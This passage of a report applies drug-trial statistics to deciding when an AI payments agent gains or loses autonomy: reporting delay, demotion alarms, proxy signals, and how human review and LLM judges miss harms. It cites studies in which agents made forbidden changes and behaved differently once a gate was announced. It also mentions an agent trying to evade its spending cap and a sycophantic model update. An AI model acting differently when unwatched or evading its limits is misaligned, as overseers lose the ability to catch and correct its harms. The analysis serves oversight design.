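If the company waits for 95% of delays to elapse, the payments agent still has a 78% chance of promotion, because waiting doesn't correct for underreporting. Once underreporting is corrected, weighting pending payments is the best choice at week 16 because it uses all 16,000 payments, while the maturity window discards three-quarters of them. The cap then adds eight weeks for little benefit, though it would be more useful if the company were unsure of its delay curve.

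A company could also copy the POD designs and ask how likely the pending reports are to change its decision. van Werkhoven and colleagues suggest a simple version for trials, in which there is no reason to pause if the decision would be the same whether all or none of the pending patients have a toxicity. That check doesn't help with rare harms, because 4,000 harmful payments would change any decision, so estimating a probability works better. Suppose the company initially thought its agent was equally likely to have a harm rate of 0.5% or 0.1%, and it has received no reports by week four. The chance that late reports about those payments would reverse the promotion is then about 14%. The company would promote the agent if it accepted a 20% chance of reversal, but would wait if its limit were 10%.

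**Small steps** limit the damage from a wrong decision. The company might first stop requiring approval for a tenth of payments. If the agent's harm rate were still 0.5%, it would make about 6 harmful payments without approval in the next 12 weeks, compared with 60 after a full promotion. But evidence for the next step arrives ten times more slowly if the company counts only those payments.

Raising the agent's payment limit in steps avoids some of that delay. If most payments are under $100, no longer requiring approval for those produces a lot of evidence at little risk. But customers may not bother to report small losses. If *r* were 10% for small payments instead of 30%, the company would need three times as many of them to get the same evidence. A good record on small payments is also weak evidence about fraud if criminals mostly forge large invoices. The company should therefore estimate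 *r* separately at each step and audit the first payments of each new kind.

### Weighing wrongful promotion against needless delay

No gate can avoid both errors, so the company has to decide how bad each one is. It should promote the agent when:

**chance the agent is unsafe × loss from wrongful promotion < chance it is safe × loss from needless delay**

Suppose that promoting an unsafe agent would lead to 100 harmful payments that approval would have stopped before the company noticed the problem. At $500 each, the company would lose $50,000. Keeping approvals for a safe agent would waste $5,000 of staff time. The company should then promote the agent only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

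With the same even prior and no reports by week four, the agent has about a 15% chance of being the unsafe one, so the company should wait. If no report comes in the next five days, that chance falls below 9%. One report at week four would instead raise it from 15% to 46%, because the unsafe agent produces reports five times as often. If the company valued the two losses equally, it would promote the agent even at 46%.

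The answer therefore depends heavily on whose losses the company counts. A manager who counts only staff time and refunds will underestimate the loss from wrongly promoting an agent.

Zhou and Ji recommend a similar approach for choosing a trial design. They weight each kind of error and the length of the trial, simulate the candidate designs, and pick the one with the lowest total loss. A company could do the same with its own gate before using it.

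Another trial design, called BOIN, turns error rates directly into thresholds. *Introduction of accelerated BOIN design and facilitation of its application* (2023) explains that it minimises the summed chances of a wrong decision when the true risk is below, at or above the target. For one 30% target, doctors raise the dose if fewer than 23.6% of patients have had a toxicity, lower it if more than 35.8% have, and otherwise keep it. Zhou and Ji give the formula for the lower threshold:

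**threshold = ln[(1 − a) ÷ (1 − b)] ÷ ln[b(1 − a) ÷ (a(1 − b))]**

Here *b* is the target, and *a* is a risk low enough to justify a higher dose. If the payments company uses its limit of 0.2% for *b* and 0.1% for *a*, the threshold is 0.144%. So even when the company considers both errors equally bad, the estimate should be clearly below the limit before it promotes the agent. The gap between the two thresholds also keeps an agent from being promoted and demoted with every new report.

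### Checking the gate every week

The error rates in the table apply to a single check on a date fixed in advance. But a manager is likely to check every week and promote the agent the first time it passes, which gives an unsafe agent many chances to pass by luck.

If the payments company started weekly checks in the first week, its agent would have an 84% chance of passing the first one, because there would probably be no reports yet and an estimate of zero is below any limit. Starting at week four prevents that. But weekly checks from week four to week 16 still give the agent about a 22% chance of promotion, compared with 0.3% for a single check at week 16. The company has the same data at week 16 either way, so the extra errors come from promoting the agent in an earlier week when its estimate happened to be low.

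One correction is to set the number of checks in advance and divide the permitted error among them. To keep the total risk at 5% over three checks, each check needs about 98.3% confidence. If there are no reports, the effective exposure required then rises from 1,500 to about 2,050, which takes ten and a half weeks instead of eight and a half.

A company that wants to check at any time can use a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two harm rates explain the record. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, the ratio is:

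**(0.001 ÷ 0.002)^reports × exp[(0.002 − 0.001) × effective exposure]**

If the company promotes the agent only when this ratio reaches 20, an agent with a true rate of 0.2% or more has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever passing, however often the company checks. With no reports, the ratio reaches 20 at an effective exposure of about 3,000, which takes just under 14 weeks. Each report raises the required exposure by about 690. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% would take about 37 weeks on average to pass, so a few planned checks are usually better if the company can keep to them.

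Drug trials can also involve a new decision with almost every patient. Their designers account for this by simulating the whole trial, including every decision. Van Werkhoven and colleagues call such simulations essential. A company can simulate thousands of agents with harm rates just above its limit, apply its real schedule of checks, and tighten the gate until few enough pass.

### Where the comparison with drug trials fails

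Autonomy levels are harder to rank by risk than drug doses. Trial designers assume that a higher dose is at least as toxic as a lower one, so a toxicity at the third dose is also evidence against the fourth. But a $5,000 payment to a regular supplier may be safer than a $50 payment to a new one, and an agent that pays bills well may be bad at issuing refunds. Some trials have a milder version of this problem. Hawila and Wages describe a radiotherapy trial in which doctors knew which of two patient groups was likely to tolerate treatment better, but not by how much. A company could likewise set separate levels for known and new suppliers, but for many of an agent's tasks nobody knows which is riskier.

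Statisticians also treat patients as independent, since one patient's reaction does not cause another's, but an agent can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of payments. In the earlier example with 200 suppliers, where the payments agent gets either all of a supplier's payments wrong or none, its chance of having no reports at week four rises from 11% to about 40%, because the sample may include no supplier whose payments it gets wrong. A promotion could then add such a supplier with hundreds of pending payments. The company should limit pending payments per supplier as well as in total.

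The drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a company may replace an agent's model every few months. If it replaces the model every 12 weeks, each version will be retired before any of its payments is 12 weeks old, so a 12-week maturity window would never allow a promotion. The company would have to weight pending payments, rely on audits, or justify carrying over part of the old version's record.

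## What should trigger demotion before harm is confirmed?

An agent that has passed its gate may still be unsafe, or may become unsafe when its model or its work changes. If the company waits for confirmed harm before demoting it, the agent keeps causing harm. The company should demote the agent on early signals, such as a cluster of complaints or a rise in the errors a monitor finds, and investigate afterwards. But these signals are proxies, and some barely change when harm increases.

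The payments agent makes 5 harmful payments a week. If customers reported every one, after four weeks on average, about 20 (5 × 4) would be unreported at any moment. At ten times the volume, there would be 200. But customers report only 30% of harms. After six months the agent has made 130 harmful payments, of which customers have reported about 33 and will report another 6. The other 91 will never be reported.

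Confirming harm takes even longer. If a bank took the full 45 or 90 days that US rules allow for investigating an error, the agent would make another 32 or 64 harmful payments before the bank finished.

### Harms already committed

Demotion does nothing about harm the agent has already caused. To find that harm, the company needs a look-back review of the agent's actions before the demotion. The company should first cancel any payments the agent has scheduled but not sent. Reviewers can then check the payments most like the ones customers complained about, such as those to the same suppliers, along with a random sample of the rest. If the sample shows that the harm began earlier than the company thought, reviewers should go further back.

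The company then has to reverse what it can. A supplier will usually return a duplicate payment, but money sent to a fraudster may be gone within days, so reviewers should start with payments the company can still recover. The company should also notify affected customers who haven't complained. They may have paid overdraft fees that the company can't see, and their 60 days to report the error to their bank may be running out.

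Restoring an earlier version of software is easier than undoing its effects. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable, but it could not withdraw advice that users had already acted on. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2025), it changed the model's standing instructions late on a Sunday night to reduce the problem quickly, then began a full return to the previous version on Monday. A quick partial fix followed by a full reversal is a sensible order for demotion too.

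After demoting the payments agent, the company will still receive about 6 reports about payments made before the demotion. It should record each harm under the date of the payment. Otherwise it may conclude that the demotion failed.

### When an early signal is a valid proxy

| Signal | When it arrives | Harm it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections and overrides | When a person reviews the action | Anything the reviewer can't see |
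| Near misses, such as a payment that a spending cap blocks | Immediately | Harmful actions that no safeguard blocks |
| Unconfirmed complaints | When customers notice a problem | Harms that nobody reports |
| An automated judge's verdicts | Within minutes | Anything absent from the record the judge reads |

Medicine has long used such substitutes, called surrogate endpoints. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines a surrogate endpoint as a replacement for a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022), a good surrogate must predict the outcome for individual patients, and a treatment's effect on the surrogate must predict the treatment's effect on the outcome.

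The first condition can hold without the second. Breast cancer patients with no tumour left after drug treatment and surgery had later relapses and similar events at less than half the rate of other patients. Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on how many patients had no tumour left explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those events. In eight trials of drugs for one type of early breast cancer, however, the effect on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival.

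For the payments company, the first condition means that payments with high risk scores are harmful more often. The second means that when a new version of the agent lowers the score, harm falls too. To test the second, the company would need to compare several versions on both the score and fully matured outcomes or audits. Few companies will have enough versions to do this well.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why the second condition can fail, and all of them apply to agents:

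- **The change has a separate effect on the outcome.** A new version might make fewer arithmetic errors, which reviewers correct, but trust forged invoices more readily.
- **Something else drives both measures.** Complicated invoices might lead to more corrections and more harm. Making the agent's explanations clearer could reduce corrections without making any payment safer.
- **People respond to the proxy.** If staff add checks whenever corrections rise, the version with more corrections may cause no more harm than the other.

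A proxy can improve while the outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of cardiac death, but increased cardiac deaths. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* reports that fluoride made bones denser but increased fractures. A small improvement in a proxy is especially weak evidence, because the true effect on the outcome could still be harmful even if the proxy and outcome usually move together.

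OpenAI had a similar experience with its agreeable model. *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that offline tests of the update generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers.

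A valid proxy can also stop being valid. In advanced colorectal cancer, treatments' effects on the time before the disease progressed once explained 98% of the variation in their effects on survival. In a later analysis, when patients had more treatments to try after progression, they explained 46%. A company should therefore recheck its proxies whenever it changes the agent or its safeguards.

A proxy too weak to justify promoting an agent can still justify demoting it, because a false warning wastes staff time, while false reassurance exposes customers to harm. For demotion, a proxy that stays flat when harm rises is a more serious problem than one that gives false warnings.

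### What automated judges catch

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested automated judges on tau2-bench, where agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. Two agent models each attempted 90 airline and retail tasks three times under each of four conditions, producing 2,160 episodes. Two people then labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any automated verdict. In 11 of them, the agent had made a premature commitment, meaning that it changed the database when it should have refused, for example by cancelling a reservation against the policy.

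The table shows how judges did when they could read the full transcripts.

| Evaluator | Premature commitments passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| gpt-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| gpt-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| gpt-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

The gpt-4.1 judges passed almost every forbidden change. The newer gpt-5.6 Sol did better, but giving it the policy made it reject most of the correct episodes as well. The simple rule compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one took place. Somebody has to specify in advance whether a change is called for, and the rule doesn't check whether a required change had the right content. For payments, it would catch a payment made when no bill was due, but not a bill paid to the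 wrong account.

In the main experiment, the gpt-4.1-mini judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of episodes but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2%, so its consistency did not indicate accuracy.

Sol missed 6 of the 11 cases that matter most, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 23% to 83%. Im and a colleague were the only annotators, all the judges came from one company, and the labelled sample was chosen to cover different patterns of disagreement. The percentages may not carry over to other work, but the results are a good reason to test a judge on known failures before relying on it.

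Other recent studies suggest that the information a judge receives matters at least as much as the model used. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 single errors in records of agents working with simulated patient files. When six open-weight judges saw only the final answer, they could not detect errors that left it unchanged, and they flagged 56% of correct runs. When given the agent's actions and the patient data, they detected most errors and flagged about 7% of correct runs. A majority vote of the judges combined with a rule-based checker caught 97% of the errors.

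*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) found a similar difference with simulated refunds. A judge that saw only the reply flagged a third of the clean runs. When told to check every step, the same model caught all 200 errors that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of 100 clean runs. It still missed most of the false promises that Mohammadi added to replies.

Even newer judges have trouble detecting some harms. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges including GPT-5.6 and Opus on the records of web agents. The generative judges' F1 scores, which combine the share of warnings that are right with the share of cases caught, were only 27% to 34% for unintended side effects but 84% to 90% for agents repeating themselves. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), judges of coding agents agreed well with people on concrete questions, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled to tell whether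 it had followed its instructions throughout a long task.

The gate also has to respond to a judge's warnings. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a food-ordering agent whose gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, but none of these notes triggered the gate because its developers had connected it only to technical failures, such as the agent not responding.

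When harm is rare, a judge's raw warnings are hard to use. If gpt-5.6 Sol without the policy had the same error rates on payments, it would flag about 200 good payments a week. A rise in the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.5% would add about one flag a week, which would be hard to notice because the weekly count normally varies by a dozen or so. Ghafouri's strongest judge is more promising. If 1% of actions were faulty, 25% of its warnings would be correct, which implies about 14% at the payments agent's rate of 0.5%. It would give around 30 warnings a week, 4 of them correct, and a person could check them far more quickly than they could approve 1,000 payments.

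### An alarm that adds up evidence

A single report is weak evidence, but several close together can show that an agent has become worse. Suppose the company promotes the safer agent from the earlier comparison, which harms 0.1% of payments, and a model update then raises that rate to 0.5%. If each harm has a 30% chance of being reported, reports will eventually rise from 0.3 to 1.5 a week.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running score. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) traces the method to Page in 1954. Each week the company calculates:

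**new score = old score + reports this week − 0.75, or zero if that is negative**

The 0.75 is (1.5 − 0.3) ÷ ln(1.5 ÷ 0.3), where 0.3 and 1.5 are the weekly report rates the chart is designed to distinguish. The score tends to fall back to zero while the agent is safe, and rises by an average of 0.75 a week once reports reach 1.5 a week.

Suppose the company demotes the agent when the score reaches 2. Three reports in one week would trigger demotion (3 − 0.75 = 2.25), as would two reports in each of two consecutive weeks. The general theory guarantees an average of at least e^(2 × ln 5), or 25 weeks, before a false alarm. This chart's actual average is about 146 weeks, because reports come in whole numbers and the score usually jumps well past the threshold.

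| Score that triggers demotion | Average time to a false alarm | Detection time if reports are immediate | Detection time with a four-week mean delay | Harmful payments before detection, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 weeks | 2.2 weeks | 4.6 weeks | 23 |
| 2 | 146 weeks | 3.5 weeks | 6.7 weeks | 34 |
| 3 | 730 weeks | 4.8 weeks | 8.5 weeks | 42 |

At a threshold of 2, reporting delay nearly doubles the detection time. The company should expect only 0.44 reports in the first week after the update, barely more than before, and only 1.2 even in the sixth week. When the alarm comes, customers have reported about 5 of the 34 harmful payments and will report another 5 later. The look-back review has to find the other 24. The last week with a score of zero is a reasonable estimate of when reports began to rise, so the review should start at least four weeks before that.

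A faster signal helps more than a more sophisticated chart. Suppose the company uses the monitor from the earlier test with planted faults, which catches 40% of harms, and a person confirms each catch the same day. A chart that subtracts 1 a week and triggers at 3 would detect the change in about 3.5 weeks and give a false alarm once in 446 weeks. A chart of customer reports would be slower and give false alarms more often. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies similar charts to language models' false statements, also found that the quality of the underlying score accounted for most of the gain in speed. But the monitor helps only if it can detect the new kind of harm.

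A chart also works best for the change it was designed to detect. If the update raised the harm rate only to 0.2%, reports would average 0.6 a week, less than the 0.75 the chart subtracts. Detection would take about 20 weeks even without any delay. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses these charts to decide when agents should stop reusing old reasoning, notes that a badly specified chart can take longer to detect a change than the average wait for a false alarm. A company worried about small increases should run a second chart that subtracts less and has a higher threshold.

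### Demoting quickly and promoting slowly

Many proposed gates make demotion easier than promotion. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated one such rule, called TRAP. It starts from a readiness score, where each input is between 0 and 1:

**readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk**

The score corresponds to one of six autonomy levels. If it falls by more than 0.10 in one interval, the agent immediately drops to the level that matches its new score. To rise one level, the agent must score at least 0.05 above the top of its current level's range for three intervals in a row. Otherwise, its level stays the same.

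The researchers ran TRAP on 100 simulated histories and compared it with a symmetric rule, which needs three observations in a row to raise or lower an agent's autonomy. Conditions got worse at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. The table shows how many intervals between those two points the agent spent with more autonomy than its score supported.

| How conditions got worse | TRAP | Symmetric rule |
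|---|---|---|
| Suddenly | 0.8 of 20 | 9.8 of 20 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 of 20 | 10.1 of 20 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 of 20 | 10.3 of 20 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 of 20 | 9.9 of 20 |

TRAP handles sudden drops in an agent's score very well and gradual ones badly. It reacts to how fast the score is falling, so an agent can decline a long way in small steps without losing any autonomy. In simulations of gradual decline, it demoted the agent in only 4 of 300 runs.

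This weakness matters for late outcomes because reporting delay makes a sudden change look gradual. With a mean delay of four weeks, only about 22% of the eventual rise in reports appears in the first week. The readiness score in the simulation fell by about 0.31. If that fall appeared at the same pace as the payments reports, the first step would average about 0.07, and TRAP would usually do nothing. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on how low the score is, though they haven't tested one. A cumulative-sum chart could serve the same purpose, since it adds up small changes.

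In sensitivity tests, TRAP's speed of recovery after a sudden drop depended on its promotion settings. With the standard settings, TRAP first promoted the agent again 10.7 intervals after conditions began to improve, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule. Raising the promotion margin from 0.03 to 0.07 increased TRAP's time from 9.2 to 12.6 intervals, and requiring four good observations instead of two increased it from 9.5 to 11.7. Changing the demotion threshold between 0.05 and 0.15 made no difference, probably because the simulated drops were so large.

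TRAP recovered faster, but about 56% of its promotions during recovery came while the trust input was still below 0.60, compared with 48% for the symmetric rule. All these results come from synthetic signals, with no real agent and no actual permissions attached to the levels. They are useful for finding flaws in the rule's logic, but not for estimating how much harm it would prevent.

### What quick demotion costs

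Each false alarm sends staff back to approving 1,000 payments a week. In the earlier example, a harmful payment cost $500 and a needless delay cost $5,000. At those costs, lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 prevents about 9 harmful payments, worth $4,500, each time the agent really gets worse. The extra false alarms cost about $1,400 a year. The lower threshold is worth it if the agent gets worse at least once about every three years, which seems likely for a company that changes its model every few months.

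That calculation assumes that approval stops every harmful payment. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of planted commands. If staff caught the same share of harmful payments, the saving would be about $600, and the lower threshold would pay for itself only if the agent got worse about every five months. Demotion should therefore include measures that don't depend on an attentive reviewer, such as a lower spending cap or a one-day hold on payments to new suppliers.

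Automated checks need testing too. Im added safeguards that checked each database change before the agent made it and found no significant reduction in premature commitments. In two episodes he traced, the checker rejected valid requests because the shortened record it received left out the order's status or the customer's authentication.

How much a false alarm matters also depends on how the agent regains its autonomy. If it has to build a new record with no reports, that takes at least eight and a half weeks. A safe agent would then spend at least a quarter of its time needlessly demoted at a threshold of 1, compared with about 5% at a threshold of 2. An audit can settle the question sooner. If auditors who would notice any harm check 600 recent payments and find none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the rate of harmful payments. A safe agent with a rate of 0.1% would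 have only a 55% chance of a clean result, so one harmful payment in the sample should lead to a larger audit rather than automatic failure.

An agent near the alarm limit may also be demoted and promoted repeatedly, which disrupts staff and makes its record hard to interpret. To prevent this, the company should require stronger evidence for promotion than a chart that has returned to zero. It should also find out what caused the alarm before restoring autonomy, since an agent with the same fault will probably trigger another one.

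Demoting the agent only on the affected kind of work reduces all of these drawbacks. If the complaints concern new suppliers, who receive 100 of the 1,000 weekly payments, staff can approve those while the agent continues with the other 900. A narrow demotion also gives teams less reason to keep quiet about problems. But the company should first audit some of the other 900, because customers may be slower to notice errors there.

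Some events should trigger demotion without any chart. If the agent empties a customer's account or tries to get around its spending cap, the company should suspend it the same day, however good its record is.

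## How does promotion change the evidence about the agent?

Before promotion, a person reviews every payment the agent proposes. After promotion, most payments go out without review, and the company learns of errors mainly from customers. The agent's record can therefore improve just as customers begin to suffer more harm.

### When review falls from 100% to 10%

The invented payments agent proposes 5 harmful payments a week. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the harmful payments they look at, and customers eventually report 30% of those that go out. The company promotes the agent and then reviews a random 10% of payments.

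| Per week | All payments reviewed | 10% reviewed | 10% reviewed, and the agent makes twice as many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful payments proposed | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Caught by reviewers | 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Harmful payments that go out | 2 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| Eventually reported by customers | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Errors in the company's record | 3.6 (0.36%) | 1.7 (0.17%) | 3.4 (0.34%) |

Promotion more than doubles the harm to customers, yet the recorded error rate halves and drops below the company's limit of 0.2%. Even if the agent then made errors twice as often, its recorded error rate would be slightly lower than before promotion. Because errors are reported late, the recorded rate would be even lower in the first weeks. After four weeks, the company would have recorded about 3.3 errors in 4,000 payments, or 0.08%.

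Reviewers now see one payment in ten, so the company can correct for the change by counting each error they catch as ten. That gives an estimate of 3 errors a week, the same as before. The correction works only if the reviewed 10% is chosen at random, and the estimate is noisy because reviewers would catch about one harmful payment every three weeks.

### Outcomes that a refusal hides

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies a related difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes come from defendants the judges selected, not a random sample. Under an approval rule, an agent's record has the same defect, because nobody sees what a rejected action would have done.

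A stricter rule is much easier to evaluate than a looser one. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a lender that wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. Repayment data showed who was right when the officers had approved a loan that the system would have refused, but there was no such data in the opposite case because no loan was made. Promoting an agent loosens the rule, so outcome data is missing for the decisions that promotion would change.

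The record from before promotion can still give a range for the harm rate without approval. Suppose that each week reviewers reject 10 of the agent's payments and approve 990, of which 2 turn out to be harmful. That rate would be 0.2% if all the rejected payments were harmless and 1.2% if all were harmful. The width of the range equals the share of payments that reviewers rejected, so more weeks of the same data will not narrow it.

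The 2017 paper's method, contraction, uses differences between decision-makers. It takes the cases that the most lenient judge released, has the model refuse some of them until it is as strict as another judge, and compares their failure rates. D'Amour says newer work narrows the range by combining outcomes from two groups of decision-makers in a randomised trial. The payments company could randomly assign payments to stricter and more lenient reviewers, though the lenient ones would let more harm through.

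An auditor can find out whether a rejected invoice was genuine by asking the supplier. A court has no similar way to learn whether a defendant jailed before trial would have appeared. A rejected prescription is more like the court's case, because nobody can know what side effects a drug would have had on a patient who never took it.

### Early harm and late harm

A record also has to show when harm occurred within a piece of work. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a monitor scores four actions for risk at 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The current gate lets all four actions run. A proposed gate would stop the agent at the third action because its score is above 0.94.

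Suppose the log records only that the run caused harm. The new gate would have prevented the harm if the fourth action caused it, but would have stopped the agent too late if the second action did. The log is the same in both cases, so collecting more logs like it does not help determine whether the gate would have prevented the harm.

In their tests, they used 300 runs of an agent in a sandbox to certify that harm under a stopping gate was at most 6.4% when the log recorded harm for each step. Without that detail, they could certify only that it was at most 15.9%.

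Gates that let an agent try again after a refusal are harder to assess, because logs from an agent that was never refused contain no record of what it would do after a refusal. Zhao, Xu and colleagues had 7,200 logged runs with which to judge two such gates against a harm ceiling of 25%.

| | Range from the log alone | Estimate after targeted reruns | Harm in live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
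| Gate 2 | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

The researchers could not settle either case from the log alone, so they restored the sandbox to the point where each gate would first have intervened and reran the agent from there. The reruns led to the same decisions as testing both gates live, with 15% of the agent calls.

The researchers advise keeping logs from the most permissive gate that is safe, because logs can be replayed to test a stricter gate but not a looser one. A company that starts with full approval therefore can't use its logs to test the looser gate a promoted agent would have. It could let the agent work without approval in a sandbox, but the result may not carry over, because an agent can behave differently when it knows the rules have changed. When the researchers announced the gate in the agent's instructions, the agent abandoned 181 of 400 runs, more than they had predicted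 from the earlier logs. A promoted agent might also change its behaviour if it reads in its instructions that nobody will check its payments.

These experiments used two open-weight models and a program that detected each harm as it happened. The payments company would instead get a customer's complaint weeks later, and would first have to trace it to the action that caused it.

### Do people stay vigilant?

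In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users of its coding agent turn on full automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. Anthropic's explanation, as summarised in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, is that new users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

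That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of vigilance. About 32% of them supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither rate measures how many errors users missed. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it, which would leave a more trusting group of experienced users even if nobody's attitude changed.

The same study found some human oversight in 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where errors are probably harder to spot.

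Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem approval fatigue: people who see many requests stop paying close attention to them. A high approval rate alone does not prove this, since a perfect reviewer of the payments agent would approve 99.5% of payments. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands provides better evidence. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, though part of that drop could be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of requests to run a single command, so they may well scrutinise a few large decisions better than many small ones.

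Reviewers' habits also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's record to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews and their latest tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

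Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers approved more while commenting less. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. The study did not directly measure code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so it shows that scrutiny became lighter but not that it became too light.

A laboratory experiment avoids that problem because the researchers knew which code was wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made errors the supplied checks did not catch. Participants failed to fix the error in 43 of 71 tasks with such an error. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

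A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a hidden error came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, participants dealt with it in 12 of 24 cases. With one correct task in between, they did so in 1 of 11. The samples are small, but they suggest a problem for gating, because an agent that makes fewer obvious mistakes gives its reviewers fewer reminders to look for hidden ones.

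Delay probably makes this worse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for someone who means to be careful. A payments reviewer who hears about a mistake six weeks later, or never, gets little reward for care. The company can't see the problem in its approval log either, because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, a record of accept and reject decisions does not distinguish a considered approval from a rubber stamp. The company can tell them apart by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

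### When a report costs a team its agent

If reports lead to demotion, people who benefit from the agent have a reason not to make them. At the payments company, demotion would return 1,000 approvals a week to the team that uses the agent. Suppose that team also handles complaints, and its clerks, without lying to anyone, begin to settle two-thirds of them with a quick refund and no log entry. The reporting probability drops from 30% to 10%, and the recorded harm rate from 0.15% to 0.05%. The company, still dividing by 0.3, estimates a true rate of 0.17% and keeps the agent at its level.

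Aviation has dealt with a similar conflict by protecting people who report. In the United States, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, collects confidential safety reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for groups including pilots, dispatchers, flight attendants and technicians. They suggest separate systems for learning and for accountability.

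It is harder to establish how much the protection itself achieves. The reporting rate for wildlife collisions is 91%, but hitting a bird is rarely anyone's fault, so those reporters had little to fear even without protection. A large number of confidential reports would not settle the question either without a count of unreported incidents.

Protecting clerks who report errors from discipline would also solve only part of the problem for agents, because the clerk's team still loses its agent. The company could cover the cost of extra approvals when a team's own report led to the demotion. It could also send complaints to staff who do not depend on the agent, and base routine promotion decisions on audits, which a team cannot influence by keeping quiet.

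### How much of an old record to keep

When an agent's model changes, the old version's record may no longer be good evidence of how the agent will behave. In Zhao, Xu and colleagues' tests, a new model given the same inputs reproduced none of 99 logged runs, while the old model reproduced all of them. Nobody could therefore read the new model's harm rate from the old logs, though this does not mean that the new model was more harmful.

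One simple approach is to count the old record at a discount:

**total effective exposure = new exposure + weight × old exposure**

The company should discount old reports of harm by the same weight. Suppose the old version reached an effective exposure of 1,500 with no reports, which is enough to pass the gate. The table shows what the new version would then need to pass, and how likely it would be to pass if the update had raised its harm rate to 0.5%.

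| Weight on the old record | New exposure needed | Weeks without a report | Chance that the harmful version passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 8.5 | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 750 | 5.5 | 2.4% |
| 0.9 | 150 | 2.2 | 47% |

A weight of 0.5 saves three weeks at a modest risk, while 0.9 nearly removes the gate. The company needs a basis for choosing the weight, such as how much past updates changed the harm rate found in audits. Without one, it should start with a weight near zero.

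Comparing the two versions on old cases can justify keeping more of the old evidence. Suppose the company runs the new version on the 4,000 bills that the old one handled, without sending any money, and the new version proposes the same payment for 3,920 of them. The old outcomes, including harms that customers have yet to report, still apply to those bills. Auditors can check the 80 that differ. This should work better for payments than for long coding sessions, where an early difference changes the steps that follow.

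A new mix of tasks can raise the harm rate even if the agent stays the same. In the earlier audit example, 3% of payments to new suppliers were harmful, compared with 0.2% of the rest. If new suppliers' share of payments grew from 10% to 30%, the overall rate would rise from 0.48% to 1.04%. The company can account for this by keeping a separate rate for each kind of task and recalculating the overall rate for the new mix. It has no old record to discount for a kind of task the agent has never done.

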